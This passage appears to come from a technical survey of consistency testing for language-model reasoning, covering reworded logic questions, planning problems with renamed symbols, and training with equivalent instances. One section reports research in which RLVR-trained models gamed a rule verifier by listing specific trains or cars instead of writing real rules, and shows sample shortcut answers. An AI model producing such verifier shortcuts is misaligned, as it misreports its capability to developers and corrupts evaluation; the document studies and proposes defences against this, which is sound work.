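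Successes on the four forms are unlikely to be independent, since a problem that is hard in one form is usually hard in the others. With the same four accuracies, a model that always failed on the same problems would solve all four forms in 83% of cases. Interpreting a full-consistency rate of 48% therefore requires knowing how often the model gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated.

The rates below 5% do reveal something about accuracy. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the accuracies on the four forms, the share of problems with at least one wrong answer can't exceed the sum of the four error rates, so

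$$P(\text{all four right}) \ge a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 - 3$$

If the left side is below 0.05, the average accuracy must be below 76.25%, no matter how the errors are distributed. If successes were independent, it would be at most about 47%. So the models with such low rates are inconsistent and also get many individual questions wrong.

Wasi and colleagues report full consistency above 98% for people, far above the best models, so random errors at the human rate can't explain the models' results. But a benchmark on which people almost never make mistakes may reveal little about problems that people also find hard.

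*FormInv* (2026) tries to separate inconsistency from difficulty. In its main test, nine models judge whether 366 versions of 50 mathematical theorems are true or false. The researchers looked only at the 43 theorems that all the models had judged correctly in the original wording. Rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 18 of them (41.9%) and DeepSeek V3's on two (4.7%).

These percentages also depend on the number of rewordings, which averages about six per theorem. If a theorem counts when any rewording changes the answer, and the changes are independent, a 9% chance for each rewording is enough to produce 41.9%. The difference between the models is more informative than either percentage because both models received the same texts, so a faulty or difficult text alone can't explain why one changed its answer nine times as often.

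The researchers also repeated the original prompt at temperature zero, found almost no variation, and concluded that the rewording caused all the observed inconsistency. This conclusion is too strong, because their software stored earlier replies and may have returned them for the repeated prompts, which would make the replies match automatically. Even without stored replies, repeats at temperature zero almost always agree, so they are a weak test of random variation.

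Faulty paraphrases were a problem in this study too, where 47% of the automatically generated paraphrases that varied the logical connectives changed the meaning. The researchers also found faulty paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups in another benchmark, MathCheck, and removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

The results of de Zarzà and colleagues are harder to use. They compared seven models on 19 problems and report that larger models aren't more stable than smaller ones. They count a reply as stable if its similarity to the reference solution changes by less than 0.05 when the problem is reworded. Among their three pairs of related models, the smaller one was the more stable in only one:

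| Family | Smaller model stable | Larger model stable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The score changes were smaller on average for the smaller Hermes 4 model and the larger gpt-oss model. So the claim that size doesn't guarantee stability is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that smaller models are generally more stable.

Two correct solutions can also differ in wording by more than the similarity score's threshold allows. The most stable model, the smaller Qwen3, had an average score of only 0.514, compared with 0.667 for the smaller Hermes, so its replies may have been stable without being good. Each model attempted each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, so chance affected the results. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may also have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

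All seven models did worse when de Zarzà and colleagues added a contrasting scenario or a common misconception to the problem, with average drops ranging from 0.088 to 0.449. This is the study's most uniform result, but the researchers acknowledge that the change doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning. The result therefore shows that misleading context can distract models, not that they fail on equivalent problems.

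### Planning with every name replaced

Planning problems avoid most of the difficulties with English, because a PDDL description formally specifies what each action requires and does. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and running an elevator. They then replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. Each model had one attempt per problem, and the VAL program checked all the plans.

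| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program and a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Names make no difference to such a program.

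GPT-5 solved fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones in all eight domains. Its net loss of 53 out of 360 would be statistically significant no matter how many individual results flipped between solved and unsolved. The evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less clear, with a net loss of only 14 problems. It solved fewer renamed problems in seven domains, but the difference was a single problem in four of these, and in Transport it solved four more with random names. If more than 51 of the 360 results flipped, the net loss would not be significant at the 5% level.

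GPT-4.1 failed on every renamed problem, including renamed versions of all 20 it had solved, as one would expect if its limited planning ability depended on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have depended on them less, since it still solved 231 of the renamed problems, almost as many as Scorpion Maidu.

One possibility is that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the problems despite the random names and recalled what it had learned about them. Its reasoning shows that it did often recognise four of the domains from their structure. In Sokoban, for example, it identified a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four:

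| Domains | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 | −7 |
| Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 | −7 |

The net loss was the same in both groups, so recognition can't explain most of the model's success with random names. Recognition may still have helped in the recognised domains, where the loss might otherwise have been larger.

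Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. This supports the explanation that the renamed problems are harder to read, since the model could still work out the plans but needed more reasoning to do so. Some failures may mean only that it ran out of tokens. A test that records only whether the plan is valid does not measure this extra reasoning, so two models can have the same violation rate even if one needs far more than the other.

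Belcamino and colleagues also studied planning with meaningless names, but they trained a small model on the renamed problems before testing it. It produced valid plans for 71.4% of 1,000 test problems, compared with 82.9% for a model trained and tested on ordinary names. They take this gap as confirmation that the model uses the meaning of the names.

Most of the decline came from the Maintenance domain, where valid plans fell from 98 out of 100 to none. All ten domains together lost 115. In the other nine combined, the share of valid plans fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and in Blocksworld it rose from 90% to 100%.

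Changes unrelated to names had similar effects. When Belcamino and colleagues removed step numbers and brackets from the plans but kept the ordinary names, the overall rate fell to 72.2%, mostly because Blocksworld dropped from 90% to 4%. Even with the format unchanged, the Blocksworld rate was 96% after the first round of training, 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The researchers trained each version only once, so the collapse in Maintenance could come from an unlucky training run. Repeating the training several times would show whether the names were responsible.

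### What inconsistency shows about reasoning

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues hold that true reasoning requires giving the same solution to structurally identical problems. They found that all the models they tested lost substantial accuracy on variants of problems from the maths collections GSM8K and MATH.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) defines this requirement in terms of probabilities instead of single answers. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $T$ be a change that preserves the logic. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is

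$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid Tx)\big|$$

A model is approximately invariant if this distance is small for every such change. In the earlier true-or-false example, renaming lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.52 to 0.48, so the distance is only 0.04, even though the answer at temperature zero flips. Measuring the distance would distinguish slight preferences from large changes, but testers rarely have access to a model's full output probabilities.

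The paper then makes the stronger claim that if irrelevant changes affect the meaning of a model's output, the apparent reasoning reflects regularities in the training data and not logical inference. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because people are also sensitive to how a problem is presented, and the rule would exclude much of what they do when they solve problems. In *GSM-Identity*, Negi compared people and models on modified school maths problems and found that models with about 7 billion parameters performed similarly to people. Models with more than 70 billion parameters were more accurate than people and coped better with the changes.

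Consistency also does not prove that a model reasons, since a model that answers Unknown to every question is perfectly invariant. In Negi's comparison, models specialised in mathematics kept most of their accuracy on the modified problems, while general-purpose models lost a significant amount. Better reasoning could explain the difference, but so could more training on many versions of similar problems.

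The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats such losses as failures of robustness and a reason to trust a model less. This reading doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model, because someone who relies on its answers has a problem whether a harmless rewording confuses the model, overloads it or merely coincides with a random change in its answer.

The cause matters more to anyone trying to improve a model. GPT-4.1's planning scores are the best evidence so far that models rely on familiar names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer reasoning is the best evidence that the altered questions are harder to read. Noise probably contributes to most of the published violation rates, but it can't explain GPT-5's losses. The rates for logic questions in English also include an unknown number of false alarms. Results changed so much between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that we can't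 assume any of these explanations holds for language models in general.

Another planning test could help separate the first two explanations. Random strings remove the names' meanings, but they are also unfamiliar and hard to keep apart. A tester could instead swap ordinary names, so that the action called "load" takes a package off a truck and "unload" puts it on. The words would be as familiar and short as before, but their usual meanings would be wrong. A model that had trouble only with unfamiliar strings should do about as well as with the original names, while a model that relied on the names' meanings should do even worse than with random strings. Running the swapped version with several token limits would also show how much of any loss the model can recover by reasoning for longer.

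## Checking one answer against a renamed instance, and training on the result

The tests of language models described so far compare two replies, so a violation can occur by chance. A tester can instead ask for one reply and check it against two versions of the instance, but only if a program can run the reply, as it can with a logical rule. The same check can supply the reward during training, where it removes one kind of reward shortcut.

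### One rule, two sets of names

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call this method isomorphic perturbation testing. Their tasks describe some trains and their cars, state which trains go east and which go west, and ask for a minimal rule that explains the difference. The smallest example has two trains:

```
has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).    eastbound(train0).
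has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).   westbound(train1).
```

One correct answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. As a logic program, with `:-` for "if" and capital letters for any object, this becomes

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier runs the reply on the instance instead of comparing it with a stored answer. It checks that the reply picks out every eastbound train and no westbound train. But the statement `eastbound(train0)` also passes this check, although it contains no rule.

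The renaming test adds a second check:

1. The model reads the original instance and writes one reply.
2. The verifier runs the reply on the original instance.
3. A program copies the instance and gives every train and car a new name, so that `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1`. Attributes such as "red" stay the same.
4. The verifier runs the same reply, unaltered, on the copy.

A reply that passes the first check and fails the second is a reward shortcut:

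| Reply | Original | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | passes | passes |
| `train0` is eastbound | passes | fails |
| A train is eastbound if it has `car0` | passes | fails |
| A train is eastbound if it has a blue car | fails | fails |

Since the model answers only once, sampling noise can't cause a violation. Both checks run the same text through the same program, so different verdicts must come from the names in the reply. The tester doesn't need to repeat prompts to establish a baseline. Chance still affects how often a model writes a shortcut, because a second attempt at the task might produce a real rule.

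The ordinary verifier has no bug that the earlier tests of verifiers would find. Let $V(x,h)$ be its verdict on reply $h$ for instance $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the renaming. The verifier satisfies

$$V(\Phi x, \Phi h) = V(x,h)$$

for every reply, including a list of trains, because `eastbound(t1)` is correct on the copy. The new test leaves out the answer map and requires $V(\Phi x, h) = 1$. This is fair to real rules because a rule that mentions no particular object doesn't change under renaming, so $\Phi h = h$.

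The renamed copy needs names that don't occur in the original. If the program shuffled the old names instead, a list could pass by luck. A random shuffle of two trains leaves the names in place half the time, while a shuffle of ten eastbound and ten westbound trains maps the eastbound group to itself once in 184,756 times on average. In training, the new names should also change from one check to the next. If `train0` always became `t1`, a policy could earn full reward by listing both names.

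The idea extends to programs. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function and the verifier tries it on the list 3, 1, 2. A function that stores the answer to that test will pass. Adding 10 to each number exposes it, because a correct function must now return 11, 12, 13. The method doesn't apply to answers that can't be run on another instance, such as a completed Sudoku grid or a verdict of "True".

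Checking against a renamed instance also misses shortcuts that don't use names. If one eastbound train has a short red car and another has a long green car, a model can write "eastbound if it has a short red car or a long green car". This rule may only describe the two trains, but it passes on every renamed copy. Trying the rule on new trains would often catch this, but could also reject a reasonable rule. In the two-train example, "eastbound if it has no blue car" fits as well as the rule about red cars, and the two rules disagree about a train with only a short green car. Renaming never rejects a rule over such a disagreement.

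### Which models produced shortcuts

Helff and colleagues applied the test to SLR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 train tasks in four tiers of 250, called Basic, Easy, Medium and Hard. Each model attempted each task once. In this table, a task counts as solved only if the rule passes both checks:

| Model | RLVR training | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts, Hard tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
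| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | no | 2–7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and four other OpenAI models | presumed not | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

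Some shortcuts were obvious. GPT-5 mini answered one task by listing `eastbound(train0)` to `eastbound(train9)`. GPT-5 wrote a less obvious one as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so GPT-5 wrote its answer as one.

With the ordinary verifier alone, the shortcuts would have put GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the GPT-5 models on the Hard tier, in first place. It found a real rule for only 3% of the tasks, but the ordinary verifier would also have accepted its 184 shortcuts, giving it a score of about 77%. GPT-5 would have scored about 50% with either verifier.

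Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models without such training produced any, although most failed nearly all the Hard tasks and could have listed trains instead. Four of the six models with known or presumed RLVR training did. But 487 of the 500 shortcuts came from the GPT-5 family, and the researchers only presume that OpenAI trained those models with RLVR. The families also differ in ways other than training. For example, the Ministral models scored only 47% to 61% for valid syntax, so they had fewer chances to pass either check.

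The Olmo models are more informative because their training is documented. The paper's text names Olmo 3 among the models that produce shortcuts, but its results table lists none for either Olmo-3 model and 13 for Olmo-3.1 32B. The other discrepancies are trivial, such as 84 shortcuts instead of 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort and a total of 498 instead of 500. According to Helff and colleagues, Olmo-3.1 had the same training set-up as Olmo-3 32B but more RLVR. If both models were equally likely to produce a shortcut, all 13 would come from the same model in only about one in 4,000 experiments. Still, this is one pair of models, and the longer training changed other things too, such as the share of Basic tasks solved, which was 99% for Olmo-3 32B and 81% for Olmo-3.1.

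Training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low effort and 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suspect that models use some of the extra reasoning to look for ways around the verifier. The extra reasoning also raised the share of Hard tasks that GPT-5 mini solved without shortcuts from 8% to 44%.

### Training with each verifier

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on SLR-Bench with RLVR. The only difference was that one copy received its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the renaming verifier. Each run took about 500 steps, or 48 hours on 64 H100 chips. The researchers recorded both verifiers' scores throughout, on a scale up to 10.

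In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If every reply earned either 0 or 10, that gap would mean 35% of the replies were shortcuts. In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero.

This experiment is much better evidence than the comparison of finished models, because only the verifier differed. It shows that RLVR with a lenient verifier can teach a model to write shortcuts, and that RLVR doesn't always do so. It doesn't show that GPT-5 nano acquired the habit this way. The experiment used a fairly small model and one kind of task, with only one run per verifier. Helff and colleagues say the results may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

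A gap of zero doesn't show that a model has learned to find rules, since a model that solved nothing would have the same gap. Developers should track the renaming score as well as the gap. The second check takes little compute because it reruns the verifier without generating more text.

### Equivalent instances as extra training data

A developer can also add rewritten instances to the training data. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, did this with small Llama 3.2 models and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. Each line of their arithmetic puzzles defines one quantity, often in terms of others. They split each question into lines, added irrelevant ones, shuffled them all and kept the original solution.

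The puzzles then appeared in three orders. In forward order, each quantity comes after the ones it depends on. These are the average accuracies of the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Forward | Random | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Original questions with additional solutions | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Rewritten questions | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

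In the middle row, extra solutions to the same questions barely helped with the harder orders, so more training text alone wasn't enough. Another alternative was to keep the first model, have it answer eight rewordings of each question, and take the most common answer. This gave between 62% and 65% in every order but required many more replies.

Training on rewritten questions can help even where order makes little difference. On a second set of puzzles, a model trained on the original questions scored between 71% and 73% in all three orders. Training on rewritten questions raised this to between 82% and 85%. The rewritten questions seem to have helped by giving the model more varied practice, not only by reducing its sensitivity to order.

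Yao and colleagues tested mainly the kinds of change they had trained on, although they used up to 40 irrelevant lines in testing and at most four in training. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) examined whether such training transfers to new wording. Its questions describe people standing in a line ("Amy is in front of Bob") and ask whether one person is in front of another. The follow-up turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them.

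They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 45,600 examples that used six other relations, such as left and right, seniority and order of arrival. The model reached 100% accuracy on these relations, but its accuracy on front and behind stayed at about 55%, close to guessing. It gave the same answer to both versions in 56.6% of pairs, compared with 57.3% before training. Adding a penalty for differing answers had little effect.

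Reinforcement learning worked better. Jiang and Zhai used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average. They trained on 19 relations, none of which concerned positions in a line. On the relations "front" and "behind", accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.2% for the original wording and from 53.3% to 75.1% for the follow-up. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is better in general.

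The trained model's answers still depended on the wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompts twice, its answers disagreed in 6.3% of cases, down from 35.2% before training. Its answers to the two versions disagreed in 26.7% of cases, down from 42.7%. Training reduced the first kind of disagreement much more than the second, so chance explained a smaller share of the remaining disagreement between versions.

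### Rewarding agreement

Since a developer wants consistent answers, it seems natural to reward consistency directly. Jiang and Zhai gave one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus of up to a quarter of a point if the answer matched the model's answers to other versions of the instance more often than chance would predict. The bonus had no effect, because of how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four answers to a yes-or-no question are correct:

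| | Three correct answers | One wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without bonus | 1 | 0 |
| After scaling | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Reward with bonus | 1.06 | 0 |
| After scaling | +0.58 | −1.73 |

When a group has only two possible rewards, the scaling removes any change in the distance between them. All the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers. In the run that Jiang and Zhai chose for their main results, it came from only 28 of the 600 steps. The other steps left the model unchanged because the four answers to each prompt were identical.

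They then fixed the method by putting the answers to all four versions of an instance into one group and dropping the division. With the bonus, the share of pairs with the same answer rose by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another. Retraining with a different random seed changed this share by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus had no clear benefit. Jiang and Zhai explain that when the model's answers differed, the most common one was almost always correct, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in nearly the same direction as rewarding correctness.

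Agreement is more useful when no reference answers exist. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) trained models on true-or-false questions about photographs, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Cropping the picture without losing the objects leaves the answer unchanged, while mirroring the picture or swapping the objects in the question reverses it. The model earned a reward when its answers to the original and altered versions matched or differed as expected, whether or not they were correct.

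| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Reward for agreement, no reference answers | 76.8% |
| Reward for correct answers | 79.6% |

Uscidda and colleagues sample eight answers to each version and pair them across versions so that as few pairs as possible agree. Suppose there are only four answers to each version and, after applying the answer map, each group contains three "True" and one "False". Each "False" is paired with a "True" from the other group, which leaves two agreeing pairs out of four. Random pairing would produce 2.5 on average. With eight answers per version, their pairing lowers a guessing model's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.2. In the experiments, it gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for random pairing.

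Training on agreement can also beat training on reference answers that contain many errors. When Uscidda and colleagues trained on all four types of question together, agreement gave 83.8% and correct reference answers gave 86.5%. Reversing a random 10% of the reference answers lowered their result to 84.1%, and reversing 20% lowered it to 82.6%. A faulty generator usually makes systematic errors rather than random ones, so agreement may overtake its answers at a different error rate.

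### When agreement reinforces an error

A simple calculation shows when a reward for agreement goes wrong. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that a model answers the source and the follow-up of a true-or-false question correctly. The answers satisfy the relation if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agreement}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A small increase in *p* changes this probability at the rate $2q - 1$. The rate is +0.4 when *q* is 0.7, so the reward favours the correct answer, and −0.4 when *q* is 0.3, so it favours the wrong one. The model in the photograph study started at 63.4%, which probably helped it move in the right direction on most questions.

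A reward for getting both versions right doesn't have this problem. Its expected value is $pq$, which rises with $p$ at rate $q$, so it never favours a wrong answer. But it needs a reference answer, and it provides little training signal when the model almost always fails one version.

The choice of relation also matters. A model that always gives the same answer satisfies every invariant relation. In the photograph study, the correct answer should change in half of the pairs, so that model would satisfy the relation only half the time. But a model that reverses every correct answer would still get a perfect agreement score, like the earlier solver that mistook every sage for a fool.

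Majority voting is the simplest reward of this kind, because its transformation leaves the question unchanged. The training program asks the model the same question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* includes a proposition that, under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

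*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one such failure in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every question, which was correct about 2.4% of the time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel, and received full reward both times.

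*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on competition problems where a small model's majority answer was almost always wrong, agreement among the model's answers kept rising until accuracy reached zero.

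Comparing answers across rewordings may help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable on both original and rephrased questions, while under ordinary majority voting it peaked early and then declined. Agreement across rewordings can't guarantee stable accuracy, because a model that answered 0 to everything would still agree with itself. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about other safeguards, with which the reward still depends on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without reference answers works.

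Agreement can increase because a model has lost information. Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, in Qwen3-8B. The share of question pairs with the same answer rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original questions and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewritten ones.

### Keeping some relations for testing

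After a developer trains a model on a relation, passing a test of that relation mainly shows that the training worked. Jiang and Zhai's fine-tuned model answered perfectly on its training relations but barely better than chance on front and behind. Their GRPO-trained models did much better on most new relations, but their agreement on invented direction words such as "vorpward" was no better than chance. Both failures were visible only because the tests included relations kept out of training.

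An early version of Jiang and Zhai's generator accidentally gave away the answer by starting each question with a list of the people's names in the order in which they stood. A model trained on these questions scored 100.0% on the original wording and 99.9% on the follow-up, with the same answer in 99.9% of pairs. The relation reworded and reordered the statements but left the names in order in both versions. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names as well, accuracy fell to 62.3% and 66.1%.

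The developer should therefore keep whole types of transformation out of training, not just some of the instances. For CNF formulas, the training set could contain renamed variables and reordered clauses, while the test uses polarity flips and redundant clauses. For the train tasks, a model trained with the renaming verifier needs a different test, such as applying its rules to new trains. Failing a trained relation is still informative, because the model had the chance to learn it during training.

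All variants of an instance should also be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the test set may contain a training puzzle under new names. The simplest way to keep variants together is to divide the seeds before applying any transformations, but this isn't enough for very small puzzles. The 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids fall into only two orbits, so training data made from random variants of a few grids probably includes a transformed copy of every test grid.

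A set of relations used to choose among trained models is no longer an independent test either, so a developer needs another set for the final test. Jiang and Zhai trained two GRPO models and selected the one for their main results by its consistency on the twelve held-out relations. It gave the same answer in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 81.3% for the other.
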